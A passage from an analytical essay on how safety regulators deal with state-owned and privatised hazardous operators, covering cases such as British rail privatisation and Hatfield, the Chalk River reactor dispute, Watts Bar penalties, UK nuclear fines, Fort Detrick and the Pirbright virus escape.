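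A privatised railway that only matched British Rail's rate of improvement would show no benefit in this comparison. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the earlier trend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a railway with constant traffic had ten serious accidents in 1993 and four in 2003. If accidents had been falling by 5% a year before privatisation, the projection for 2003 is six, and privatisation appears to have prevented two accidents that year. If they had been falling by 7% a year, the projection is about 4.8, and the apparent benefit is less than half as large.

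Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single one can change how safe the railways appear. Evans had finished an earlier study, *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000), but the journal had not yet published it when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999. He added that 30 people had died, and that no accident involving modern trains in Britain had been nearly as severe.

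A projection can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of new rules or equipment either. If the law makes every operator fit brakes that stop a train automatically at a red signal, collisions will fall whoever owns the railway. Evans's figures are therefore good evidence that privatisation didn't make the railway more dangerous overall, but weaker evidence that private ownership saved 150 lives. In a review for the International Transport Forum that also covered Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union, Evans found no evidence that restructuring had harmed rail safety, though he had few studies to draw on.

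### Hatfield and divided responsibility

On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London. The train derailed and four people died. Opponents of privatisation have cited the crash as evidence ever since, and the way it happened gives them a strong argument.

Railtrack, a private company, owned the track and paid a contractor to maintain it, while Great North Eastern Railway ran the train. The rail had a known crack and was due to be replaced a month after the crash. The Evatt Foundation, an Australian think tank critical of privatisation, says it would probably have been replaced sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had agreed on a time to close the line during the busy summer. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, later admitted that engineers had played too marginal a role and told MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety".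 The head of Great North Eastern blamed management "somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor".

A single railway also has to choose between closing a line and leaving a cracked rail in place, but one manager can weigh the delay against the danger and take responsibility for both. When the work is divided between companies, the company that knows about the crack may not be able to stop the trains, and each can reasonably believe that another is dealing with it. Hatfield is better evidence against fragmentation than against private ownership, because Britain could have avoided this problem by selling British Rail as a single company, or created it by splitting British Rail up under state ownership.

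The rail analyst Christian Wolmar replied to Evans that privatisation had contributed to crashes. Both could be right. Divided responsibility may have caused the Hatfield derailment while other accidents became rarer, and Evans's projection compares totals, so it can't rule out a new kind of failure even if there were fewer accidents overall.

The effect of cost-cutting is harder to assess. *Are Britain's railways costing too much* (Smith, 2004) describes significant early savings in operating costs, followed by a reappraisal after Hatfield of how much maintenance and renewal the railway needed. This pattern would be expected if some of the early savings came from postponing work. The Institute of Economic Affairs highlights that broken rails were at their rarest for 40 years in 2003, but by then the industry had spent three years responding to Hatfield, so the low figure may be due as much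 to that response as to privatisation.

### When the state has to step back in

The risk of bankruptcy should make a private owner careful. But if the country can't do without the service, the owner may expect a rescue, and the threat of closure is much weaker, as it is for a government department. Railtrack went into administration in October 2001, and Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track a year later.

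USEC depended on the government for much longer. Government Executive (2001) reported that its shares had fallen from $14 at the flotation to $4.37 by January 2001. According to GAO's *USEC Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant "Cold Standby" Plan* (2001), an agreement restricted plant closures but let USEC close a plant if its credit rating fell below investment grade, which happened in February 2000. Four months later, USEC announced that it would close Portsmouth.

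*GAO says DOE misused funds to keep privatized plant open* (2001) reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had allocated $630 million to keep the plant available, and that GAO concluded he had gone beyond what the law allowed. DOE then paid USEC to maintain the idle plant until 2011. In 2012 and 2013, DOE carried out uranium deals that gave the company cash to keep operating, according to World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question* (2014). In two of these deals, DOE accepted ownership of leftover uranium and the cost of disposing of it. GAO raised legal concerns about all four deals it examined, although DOE defended its authority to make the largest.

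The government had also kept most of the liabilities. DOE remained responsible for contamination from before the 1993 lease and for all the depleted uranium hexafluoride the plants produced up to the sale. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* estimated that the government would have continuing obligations of $17.8 billion or more whether or not it sold USEC. The sale brought in about $3 billion, according to a company fact sheet that Counsel Stack reproduced. This division was fair to the buyers, who had not caused the contamination, but it left taxpayers with the largest and longest-lasting hazard.

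None of this shows that the plants became more dangerous. The NRC found no issues of concern in its last routine inspections of Paducah. But the financial evidence weakens the claim that selling a hazardous business frees the state from it. USEC also made most of the required upgrades while it was still state-owned, so the evidence gives a government little reason to sell plants to make them safer.

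The Paducah plant stopped enriching uranium on 25 July 2013. USEC's parent company filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that year as Centrus Energy. DOE took back the plant on 21 October 2014, and NRC ended the plant's certificate on 2 February 2015, as it had done for Portsmouth in 2011.

Congress had tied NRC's authority to the corporation's lease, so NRC's inspectors left when the corporation did. The contamination remained, and DOE expects the clean-up at Portsmouth to take 35 years or more, with an average of 1,000 workers. DOE is once again responsible for both the work and its nuclear safety. If Congress had tied NRC's authority to the plants, the return to state ownership would not have ended outside regulation.

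## What happens when an outside regulator confronts a state operator?

Most disagreements between an outside regulator and a state operator end with a letter or an inspection. The regulator's independence matters most when it stops or punishes work that the government wants to continue. Canada, the United States and Britain have had some well-documented clashes of this kind, but these are not a representative sample, because a regulator that quietly gives way after a minister's phone call may leave no record.

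### The shutdown at Chalk River

The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, started up in 1957. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran it under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. By 2007 the reactor was Canada's main source of the radioactive isotopes that hospitals use to diagnose and treat disease. AECL had built newer reactors to take over this work, but serious defects had kept them from producing any isotopes, according to parliamentary committee evidence on openparliament.ca.

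The reactor needed a constant flow of cooling water, even during a power cut. AECL had planned seven safety upgrades, one of which was to connect two of the eight main cooling pumps to an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake. In November 2005 the commission renewed the licence on condition that all seven upgrades were working by the end of the year. In July 2006 it renewed the licence again, for 63 months, on the understanding that AECL had finished the upgrades, although the two pumps were still not connected to the emergency supply.

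Both organisations had lost track of the job, according to Talisman International's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, a review they commissioned afterwards. Some of the commission's staff knew about the missing connections but did not tell their managers. The review found that the reactor's managers didn't think the licence required the connections, and that AECL removed the item from its tracking system in March 2007.

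It is still unclear whether AECL had broken its licence. The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) treats the connections as a licence requirement. Talisman concluded that they were a commitment the commission had relied on, but not a specific licence condition, because the licence did not spell out the seven upgrades.

The commission's staff raised the discrepancy in November 2007, when the reactor was about to shut for four days of maintenance. They told AECL that they were writing a letter advising it not to restart, but never sent it because AECL extended the shutdown itself on 22 November, according to Talisman International. The regulator therefore never formally ordered the reactor to close. However, the commission's managers held that AECL needed a licence amendment to run the reactor without the connections, and AECL did not restart without one.

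The Federal Court set out what happened over the next two weeks:

| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November | AECL proposes to restart with one pump connected. The commission replies that this needs a licence amendment, a safety case and a hearing. |
| 2 December | AECL drops the idea and says the reactor will stay shut until it can connect both pumps. |
| 7 December | AECL returns to the one-pump plan. The commission offers to speed up the hearing. |
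| 8 December | Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, asks for an immediate hearing to approve a restart. Linda Keen, the commission's president, says she is still waiting for AECL's application. |
| 9 December | AECL says it can submit the information by 13 December. |
| 10 December | The cabinet prepares a directive telling the commission to take account of patients who depend on isotopes. |
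| 11 December | The directive reaches Keen at 11 a.m. The government introduces an emergency bill that afternoon. |
| 12 December | The bill becomes law. |

The Act let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite any licence conditions on the pumps' emergency power, but all other conditions still applied. AECL announced the restart on 13 December, with one of the two pumps connected, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass*.

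On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that the affair had cast doubt on her judgement and that he might recommend her removal as president. She replied on 8 January 2008 that the allegations had no merit and asked for an independent review. A week later the cabinet removed her as president. She remained an ordinary member of the commission, on much the same salary, until she resigned in September.

### Patients and pumps

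The government had a strong case for restarting the reactor. The main isotope used in scans decays within days, so hospitals couldn't stockpile it. According to the Act, the shortage was worldwide and threatened Canadians' health. The judgment doesn't record how many patients missed a scan or treatment. But the shortage was already happening, while the pumps posed a danger only if an earthquake or some other event cut the power.

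Suppose an earthquake strong enough to cut power to the pumps had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year (an invented figure). Over 120 days, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000. If hospitals were cancelling scans every day, a reasonable person might accept that risk, especially with one pump already protected. Whether to accept it also depends on how bad the resulting accident could be, which AECL had to analyse in its safety case.

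Keen argued in her defence that she had no application to approve on 8 December. AECL had repeatedly changed its plan, and she had offered it a faster hearing. The law required her commission to prevent unreasonable risks "associated with" producing and using nuclear material, which did not obviously include harm to patients who couldn't get any. The directive changed that, but she received it only hours before the government introduced its bill. Lunn still faulted the commission in his letter for not changing its approach in response to the directive.

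The emergency law may not have saved much time. AECL had promised its paperwork by 13 December, the day it announced the restart, so the law avoided only the commission's review of the application and a hearing. Talisman reported that staff on both sides doubted they could settle the matter promptly, so those steps could still have taken significant time.

Parliament's override is easier to defend than Keen's dismissal. Parliament acted in the open, limited the exemption to one safety feature and set an end date, so it was clear who had accepted the risk. Keen's removal showed future presidents of the commission that they could lose the post for insisting on normal procedure. The best argument for removing her is that the commission, which she had led since 2001, still had no procedure for such an emergency, and that staff who knew about the unconnected pumps had not alerted their managers.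 But Lunn's main stated complaint was that she had not got the reactor running again quickly enough.

### The court ruling

Keen asked the Federal Court to declare her removal unlawful. In April 2009 Justice Roger Hughes dismissed her application because her terms of appointment as president differed from her terms as a member of the commission. Members hold office "during good behaviour", which means that the cabinet can remove them only for cause. The Act does not specify the tenure of the president, whom the cabinet chooses from among the members, and Keen's formal commission appointed her to that position "during Our Pleasure".

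Hughes followed an earlier case, *Houle*, about the vice-chairman of an immigration board. The law in that case also protected membership without mentioning the senior post, and the courts had held that the government could end the senior appointment at will. Keen argued that Canada's treaty obligations required an independent regulator, but Hughes was shown nothing in the Convention on Nuclear Safety about the tenure of the regulator's president. The government therefore owed Keen only notice and a chance to reply, and she had received both.

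The ruling did not endorse the reasons for her removal. Hughes wrote that the process would have shown "a clear lack of fairness" if the presidency had also been held during good behaviour, because the minister had given her inadequate grounds and held no independent inquiry. He also found that her letter adequately rebutted any suggestion of bad behaviour. Parliament could have given the president the same protection as the other members by adding a few words to the Act.

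The commission resumed full oversight of the reactor on 11 April 2008, according to *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor* (Dalton, 2008). It audited the seven upgrades again at the end of May. AECL began writing a procedure for deciding whether the reactor could keep running when staff discovered a fault, and both organisations agreed to keep better track of safety commitments. The supply of isotopes was still fragile. In 2009 the reactor was out of service again with a problem that waiving a licence condition would not have fixed. AECL said repairs would last until at least late that year, according to Electricity Forum's *NRU reactor not likely to go online before 2010*.

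### The Watts Bar penalties

In the United States, NRC took action against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned power company, without shutting down its reactor. On 11 November 2015, operators were starting up Unit 1 at TVA's Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) describes how they kept heating the reactor while the normal system for draining surplus cooling water was out of use. They had neither training nor written procedures for doing this safely, and the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, began to rise out of control.

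The operators stopped the rise, and nobody was hurt. The NRC was more worried about the management. Operators reported having to show that a planned step was unsafe or against procedure before they could delay it. Staff left the incident out of the control room log, and the shift manager later gave NRC investigators incomplete and inaccurate information.

In March 2016 NRC warned TVA that operators at Watts Bar were afraid to raise safety concerns. It proposed the fines, totalling $903,471, only in November 2020, five years after the incident. Under its penalty formula, NRC doubled the standard $150,000 penalty for each of two problems because TVA had neither found them itself nor done enough to correct them. It would also have doubled the $240,000 penalty for the shift manager's false account, but the law capped that penalty at $303,471. NRC (2020) also issued violations to two managers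 and an operator.

TVA's lawyers denied one of the five violations and disputed that three others were wilful. In its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021), NRC maintained that all five had occurred but accepted that those three were not wilful. That left only the $303,471 penalty for the false account, which TVA had not contested.

A second case, about alleged retaliation against two employees, went worse for the regulator. NRC had ordered TVA to pay $606,942 and banned one executive from nuclear work for five years. It withdrew the ban after its commissioners upheld a ruling that no evidence justified imposing it immediately. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, NRC's internal tribunal, then dismissed most of the case against TVA in its *Memorandum and Order* (2021). It held that the law prohibits retaliation only when it worsens an employee's terms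 of employment, and that NRC had not shown that a colleague's complaint, an internal investigation or paid leave had done so. The tribunal left open a claim about one employee's dismissal, but NRC dropped it five days later in its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021).

About a fifth of the roughly $1.5 million in penalties that NRC sought in these two cases survived. This result fits Konisky and Teodoro's assumption that public agencies are good at overturning penalties, but it doesn't show that public ownership helped TVA. TVA used procedures open to any reactor owner, and we have no similar private case for comparison. NRC's letters show no sign that Congress or the White House intervened.

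The fines probably contributed little to the changes at Watts Bar. By December 2019, almost a year before NRC proposed them, its inspectors reported that the plant "continued to make progress" on staff's freedom to raise concerns. The 2016 warning and the follow-up inspections are more likely causes. Penalties may have had some effect on the company as a whole, since NRC (2019) had separately proposed a $145,000 fine for inaccurate licensing information, a violation TVA admitted.

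### Fining Britain's nuclear sites

British regulators have won more of their cases against state sites, mostly because the operators pleaded guilty. The BBC's *AWE Aldermaston* reported that an electrician suffered arm burns during routine tests at AWE's Aldermaston warhead site in June 2017. A court fined AWE £1 million the following year, according to ONR's *AWE fined £1 million at sentencing hearing* (2018). Seven months after that fine, a contractor at Aldermaston narrowly escaped injury from an electrical flashover, and AWE received a second penalty, according to ONR's *AWE pleads guilty to Health and Safety offence* (2020).

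Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the nuclear site in Cumbria, has been in court more often. It was fined after a worker was burned at an electrical substation (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident*, 2020) and after another worker seriously injured their back (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall*, 2023). The 2024 case was about computer security (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls*, 2024).

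| Company | Offence | Sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWE | Electrician burned | November 2018 | £1,000,000 |
| Sellafield Ltd | Safety of plutonium-processing equipment | April 2019 | £380,000 |
| AWE | Electrical flashover near a contractor | December 2020 | £660,000 |
| Sellafield Ltd | Worker burned at a substation | December 2020 | £320,000 |
| Sellafield Ltd | Worker's fall from a scaffolding ladder | March 2023 | £400,000 |
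| Sellafield Ltd | Cyber security, 2019 to 2023 | October 2024 | £332,500 |

AWE is only a partial test of enforcement against the state, because private contractors still managed the company at the time of both fines. The fines also concerned ordinary electrical safety, so the courts did not have to interfere with the warhead programme.

The cyber case was closer to the site's main hazards. Sellafield Ltd admitted that it had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information and had missed required annual checks on two sets of computer systems. An ONR inspector had noted that recovering from a ransomware attack could take up to 18 months and delay work on the site's most dangerous waste. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but it said the company had known about the failings for a long time and had not responded effectively to the regulator's earlier interventions.

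The chief magistrate took the company's guilty plea and public funding into account when he set the fine, NucNet reported. This makes sense, because taxpayers would bear much of the cost, but it also means public ownership may have reduced the penalty. ONR said security had improved during the year before sentencing, under new leaders with more resources. The prospect of a conviction may have contributed to this, but the fine came too late to do so.

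Sellafield still has safety incidents despite four fines totalling about £1.4 million. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) lists several from April to September 2026. In one, a compressor supplying breathing air to workers in protective suits failed, the back-up supply failed too, and the workers had to evacuate. Heavy lead blocks also fell about six metres, and a container of special nuclear material was found damaged. A list of incidents doesn't show whether the site is becoming more or less safe, because a company that reports its mistakes openly will have a longer list. ONR also recorded good progress at Sellafield in 2025–26, including the treatment of more high-level liquid waste than in several previous years.

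ONR completed another prosecution in November 2026, involving Urenco, a uranium enrichment group part-owned by the British and Dutch governments. *Firms fined after radioactive spill at nuclear site* (Phillips and Horsburgh, 2026) reports that in 2024 a container weighing at least 11 tonnes fell from a forklift truck at Urenco's Capenhurst site and spilled at least 3.3 kg of uranium oxide powder. Nobody was harmed, which an ONR official attributed to luck. The court fined Urenco's subsidiary £50,000 and its private contractor, Babcock, £90,000. One case can't show whether Urenco's partial state ownership had anything to do with its subsidiary's smaller fine.

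### Suspending an Army laboratory

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, lost permission to do much of its work for months. The institute studies pathogens such as Ebola virus and anthrax, so it must be registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens and is partly run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

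In May 2018 a flood disabled the plant that sterilised the institute's waste with steam. CDC inspectors visited within days and let some research resume, according to KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*. The institute switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which required new equipment and working practices.

The new system did not meet the programme's standards when inspectors returned in June 2019. Maryland Matters reported that they also found staff had failed to follow local procedures and had not received regular recertification training. On 18 July the CDC sent the institute a cease-and-desist letter and suspended its registration. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019) reported that the suspension would last until the institute had corrected the problems.

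The suspension held, even though Wilson and Rachal expected regulators to fare badly in disputes between federal agencies, and both the CDC and the Army answer to the president. According to the U.S. Army (2020), the CDC lifted part of the suspension in November 2019, after which Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. After another visit, the CDC fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020, more than eight months after the suspension began.

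The Army said that neither staff nor the public had been in danger and that no infectious agent had been detected outside the containment areas. In documents later released to ABC7, the CDC classed some of the violations as "serious", and several involved infected monkeys.

The regulator had a connection to the laboratory. The CDC hired the head of its pathogen programme two years before the flood, after he had spent eight years at the institute in charge of its compliance with federal rules. He told KFF Health News that annual inspections had not found problems with the steam plant. His time at the institute could have made him more sympathetic to it, or better at knowing where to look, but it did not prevent the suspension.

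### Why the outcomes differed

Chalk River differed from the other cases in several ways, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the government to overrule the regulator. But it can suggest what a government should settle before a dispute begins.

| Case | What the regulator did | Immediate effect on the public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk River | Required a licence amendment before restart | Shortage of medical isotopes | Parliament overrode the licence and the cabinet removed the regulator's president |
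| Watts Bar | Proposed fines | None | One fine survived |
| AWE and Sellafield Ltd | Prosecuted | None | Fines stood |
| Fort Detrick | Suspended work | No comparable shortage | Suspension stood until the CDC lifted it |

The cases differ most clearly in how soon a stoppage would hurt the public. Being hard to replace does not explain the difference, because Watts Bar makes tritium for American nuclear weapons, as Exchange Monitor noted, and Fort Detrick has the only Defense Department laboratory equipped for the most dangerous viruses. But the NRC's fines did not interrupt tritium production, and delaying most research does not cancel hospital appointments the next day.

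The confrontation at Fort Detrick might have ended differently with slightly different timing or rules. The institute was still under restrictions when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but it could work on the new coronavirus because the virus was not on the list of controlled pathogens. If it had been, the CDC would have had to choose between enforcing its conditions and helping the Army look for a vaccine, and the president might not have waited for its decision.

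A partial sanction also makes it easier for a regulator to hold its position. The CDC could approve Fort Detrick's work one set of studies at a time, and NRC could fine TVA while Watts Bar kept running. The Canadian commission could not impose fines itself and had no agreed procedure for letting a reactor run temporarily with a minor fault, and its staff could not amend a licence without going to the commissioners. Talisman recommended changing all three. A stop order is usually the strongest sanction against a state body, but the government will probably end the stoppage if the public can't tolerate it.

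Secure tenure would have protected Keen, but it would not have kept the reactor shut, because Parliament could still have passed the same Act. Enforcement can also succeed without secure tenure. The CDC's director also serves at the president's pleasure, yet the Fort Detrick suspension held. Tenure may matter more in the next dispute, when a regulator who remembers what happened to a predecessor has to decide whether to object.

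Publicity can help either the regulator or the government. ONR announces its prosecutions, which makes it harder for a minister to have one dropped quietly. The Fort Detrick suspension received little attention at first. Military Times' *Senator asking questions about Army lab shutdown* (2019) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland complained that he had learned of it from the press several weeks later. The delay may have given the CDC time to act before politicians became involved. At Chalk River, publicity favoured the government because voters could see patients going without isotopes, but not the accident that the pumps were meant to prevent.

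## What changes when safety oversight moves to a new regulator?

The effect of a new regulator on safety is usually hard to see, even when the operator stays the same, because most such changes follow an accident, after which the operator is also more careful and has more money for repairs. Britain, for example, moved the inspection of its animal disease laboratories to a new regulator in 2008 because a virus had escaped from one of its most important sites. The US enrichment plants were unusual in getting a new regulator without a disaster.

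### The escape at Pirbright

On 2 August 2007, a vet went to see sick cattle on a farm in Surrey. Tests the next day confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, which harms livestock but not people. Scientists identified the strain within another day, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008). The only place in Britain known to hold it was the Pirbright laboratory site, a few kilometres away. The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but tests confirmed a third case four days later, and the disease reached eight premises in all. Early estimates put the cost above £100 million, according to *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007).

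Two main organisations shared the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a charity sponsored by a public research council, studied and diagnosed animal diseases. Merial, a private company, made vaccines. The research council also owned the land, which made it Merial's landlord.

*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) gives the fullest account of how the virus got out. In July, Merial grew two 6,000-litre batches of the strain, while the institute used only small amounts. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, but nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the semi-solid debris left over from production. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the debris, a billion infectious units would still have entered the drain.

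Merial's waste then joined the institute's in shared pipes, which led to a treatment plant more than 50 years old. The plant was supposed to kill any remaining virus with caustic soda, so the pipes had to be as well sealed as the laboratories. A survey for HSE found tree roots, corrosion and misaligned joints in the pipes, and a manhole that could overflow. Exceptionally heavy rain fell around 20 July, while contractors' lorries were driving over the ground above the pipes. The virus probably reached the surface and left the site on a vehicle.

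Spratt called this the most likely route, but no experiment had shown that live virus was in the soil. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, a gap too small to show which stock escaped. If the pipes had leaked for years, as Spratt thought likely, it is odd that they caused only one outbreak. The rain and the building work may explain why it happened that summer.

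### Who should have mended the drains?

Since 2003, the institute, Merial, the research council and Defra (the agriculture ministry) had been writing to each other about replacing the pipes. They disagreed about the cost, the design and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and the plans kept changing because of a £121 million redevelopment of the site. Each party had a defensible reason to wait for another to pay, much as Railtrack and its contractor could each leave a cracked rail at Hatfield for the other to deal with.

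Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drain, but the institute's biological safety officer didn't know this. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that HSE found Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before sending it on. An operator could therefore follow the rules and still put live virus into a leaking pipe.

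Defra was in the best position to settle the argument, because it licensed both operators. In August 2004 it told Merial that the treated waste could still be infectious and had to stay contained until it reached the caustic soda plant. But when Merial asked that year for Defra's views on replacing part of the drains, a Defra official replied that the specification was "outwith my competence".

Defra was also the institute's largest customer, paying for about 65% of its work at Pirbright, and relied on the institute in any outbreak. Defra's chief vet sat on the institute's governing body in a personal capacity. Callaghan did not doubt the officials' integrity, but concluded that Defra had too strong an interest in keeping the laboratory open to guarantee independent decisions. When Defra had concerns about biosecurity there, it issued licences for less than the usual five years and let the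 work continue.

The conflict of interest may not be the whole explanation. Defra's only sanction was to withdraw a licence, and an independent regulator with the same sanction might also have hesitated to close a national laboratory. Local councils were responsible for prosecutions, but they had no expertise in viruses, and Callaghan knew of no case in which anyone had been prosecuted. Callaghan claims only that an independent and technically competent regulator would have checked whether the drains worked.

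Inspection was divided too. Defra looked mainly at Merial's waste and a separate medicines agency looked at its vaccine production, but Spratt found the two did not exchange reports. HSE also visited the site, but mainly to protect the workers, whom this virus could not infect.

### From Defra to HSE

Callaghan recommended that HSE, which already regulated work with human pathogens, take over animal pathogens as well. His figures show how differently the two bodies were equipped in 2007:

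| | Defra | HSE's biological agents unit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | One senior vet for the highest-risk laboratories in England, four from another agency for the rest | 15 specialists in a staff of 26 |
| Training | Mostly on the job | Specific training in biosafety and enforcement |
| Yearly cost | About £100,000 | £1.54 million |
| Sanctions | Withdrawal of the licence | Improvement notices, prohibition notices and prosecution |

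The totals overstate the difference in funding, because HSE had many more laboratories to inspect. Defra spent roughly £2,700 for each of the 37 licensed laboratories in England. HSE spent about £3,600 for each of the 425 facilities in its two highest containment levels, and the same budget also covered lower-risk work. HSE's larger advantage was a full-time team that could include experts in different subjects, since one vet with other duties can't be expected to know about viruses, ventilation and drainage.

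The review had a conflict of interest of its own. Ministers asked Callaghan to lead it in September 2007, the same month he stopped chairing the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE. The head of the HSE unit that would gain the work was also a member of the review. The choice of HSE still looks sound, because Spratt had already suggested it and the other candidates were all agencies of Defra, one of which ran pathogen laboratories itself.

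HSE became responsible for inspection and enforcement in April 2008. It lacked the veterinary expertise that Defra's inspectors had, and was still recruiting when the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee published its *Sixth Report* that June. A Defra official had told the committee that HSE had specialist skills, meaning expertise in containment, that her own department lacked. While it recruited, HSE could ask scientific committees for advice, and fewer than ten of the laboratories were new to it. The government also planned to introduce charges to recover part of the cost from laboratories.

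The rest of the plan took much longer. Callaghan wanted a single law for human and animal pathogens by the end of 2008. It was never made because, according to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, the rules were based on two different Acts and the Scottish and Welsh governments had their own powers. For years, HSE inspected the laboratories while Defra and the devolved governments issued the licences. Revised arrangements began in April 2015.

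According to HSE's *Guidance for licence holders on the containment and control* (2024), HSE now also issues the licences, under agreements with Defra and the devolved governments, which still control policy. Callaghan had wanted to abolish the licences because he feared operators would assume that a licence meant the regulator had accepted responsibility for safety. The licences remain, but their conditions now require operators to assess their own risks.

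The transfer did not extend to Northern Ireland. The agriculture department there still licenses the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute, a public body that it sponsors. HSE's *CEMHD8 Risk Ranking Inspection Report* (2026) describes a licence renewal where HSE inspectors accompanied the department as advisers. This gives the department access to HSE's technical knowledge, but the department still decides whether to license a laboratory it depends on.

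### Did the laboratories become safer?

Safety began to improve before oversight moved to a new regulator. On 19 November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains, but this time the virus stayed in them. According to Anderson, this was because the Environment Secretary had made better drains a condition of renewing Merial's licence. Defra was still the regulator, so a ministry alarmed by a recent outbreak could use a licence effectively. It is harder to be as strict when there has been no outbreak for decades.

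Early in its new role, HSE also had to inspect the rest of the institute's high-containment buildings before work with live viruses could resume in them, according to the UK Government's response to Anderson.

Enforcement changed more clearly. In 2014 HSE prosecuted the institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, over experiments with foot-and-mouth virus. Laboratories keep the air pressure in rooms used for such experiments below the pressure outside, so that air leaks in and not out. Farmers Weekly's *Pirbright fined for foot-and-mouth trial failings* reported that this protection failed during an experiment one November, that there was no effective alarm, and that the failure was discovered only when investigators looked into another one the following January. The institute admitted eight breaches of its licence, but said that it had reported them itself and that no virus had escaped.

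The Pirbright Institute's prosecution was the first under the 2008 rules, according to *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures*, a notice from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, 6 Pump Court. The maximum fine was £5,000 for each breach, or £40,000 in total. The institute was fined £22,350 and paid £50,000 in costs. Parliament had given the laboratories a more capable regulator, but the penalty was trivial compared with an outbreak that cost over £100 million.

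HSE also acted against Defra's own laboratories. SHP's *Lab personnel weren't protected from live TB bacteria* reports that between 2009 and 2011 a Defra agency sent samples from Devon to Surrey for genetic testing without properly killing the bacteria that cause tuberculosis in cattle. HSE could not prosecute, so it issued a Crown censure. The case tested HSE's independence, but it was about protecting workers, which was already HSE's job before the transfer.

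It is much harder to say whether accidents became rarer. In 2021, someone asked HSE for eight years of data on safety breaches and near misses at the highest-containment laboratories, including Pirbright, and the dispute went to the Information Commissioner (ICO). This suggests that HSE does not routinely publish such figures. Even a complete list would be hard to compare with records from when Defra was the regulator, because better inspectors find more faults.

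Counting escapes doesn't help much either. Investigators also believed that an outbreak near Pirbright in 1960 came from the laboratory. If *λ* is the average number of escapes a year, the chance of none in *t* years is about *e*^(−*λt*). Two escapes in 47 years make *λ* about 0.043, so a site that had not improved at all would have a 46% chance of going the next 18 years without an escape. A clean record since 2008 would therefore be only weak evidence that the new regulator has made the site safer, and the fact that somebody competent now inspects the drains is better evidence.

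### Two departments that inspect each other

The United States left the oversight of its most dangerous pathogens with departments that run pathogen laboratories. The CDC, part of the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which suspended the Army's work at Fort Detrick. To reduce the conflict of interest, APHIS leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and the CDC leads inspections of the agriculture department's.

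The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2014, when staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria to colleagues whose laboratories were not equipped for live samples, wrongly assuming the bacteria were dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. It was much the same mistake as the one in Devon, but APHIS investigated this one, knowing that the CDC would go on inspecting its own department's laboratories.

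Mutual inspection is better than self-inspection because the inspectors have no programme of their own to protect at the site. They also understand the work. But each agency has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for leniency in return. There is no evidence that this happened in 2014, and an agency might equally be strict with a rival, but an outsider can't easily tell whether an inspection was lenient or strict.

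GAO concluded in October 2017 that the programme was not fully independent, because it was not structurally separate from some of the laboratories it oversaw. The two agencies had dealt with conflicts of interest as people raised them, without formally assessing the risks of the whole arrangement. GAO also found that they had no joint workforce plan and had not checked that inspections focused on the most dangerous activities. Laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent so long counting vials that they had less time for biological safety.

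GAO told the agencies to assess and manage these risks, but did not tell them to give up the programme. Congress assigned the work to the two departments by statute in 2002, so a full separation would need a new law. A May 2025 executive order tightened federal policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but did not move the inspectors to an independent agency.

### Japan after Fukushima

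Japan went further after a much worse accident. Until 2012 its nuclear regulator was an agency inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament blamed the March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old agency. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it is attached to the environment ministry, which doesn't build or promote reactors.

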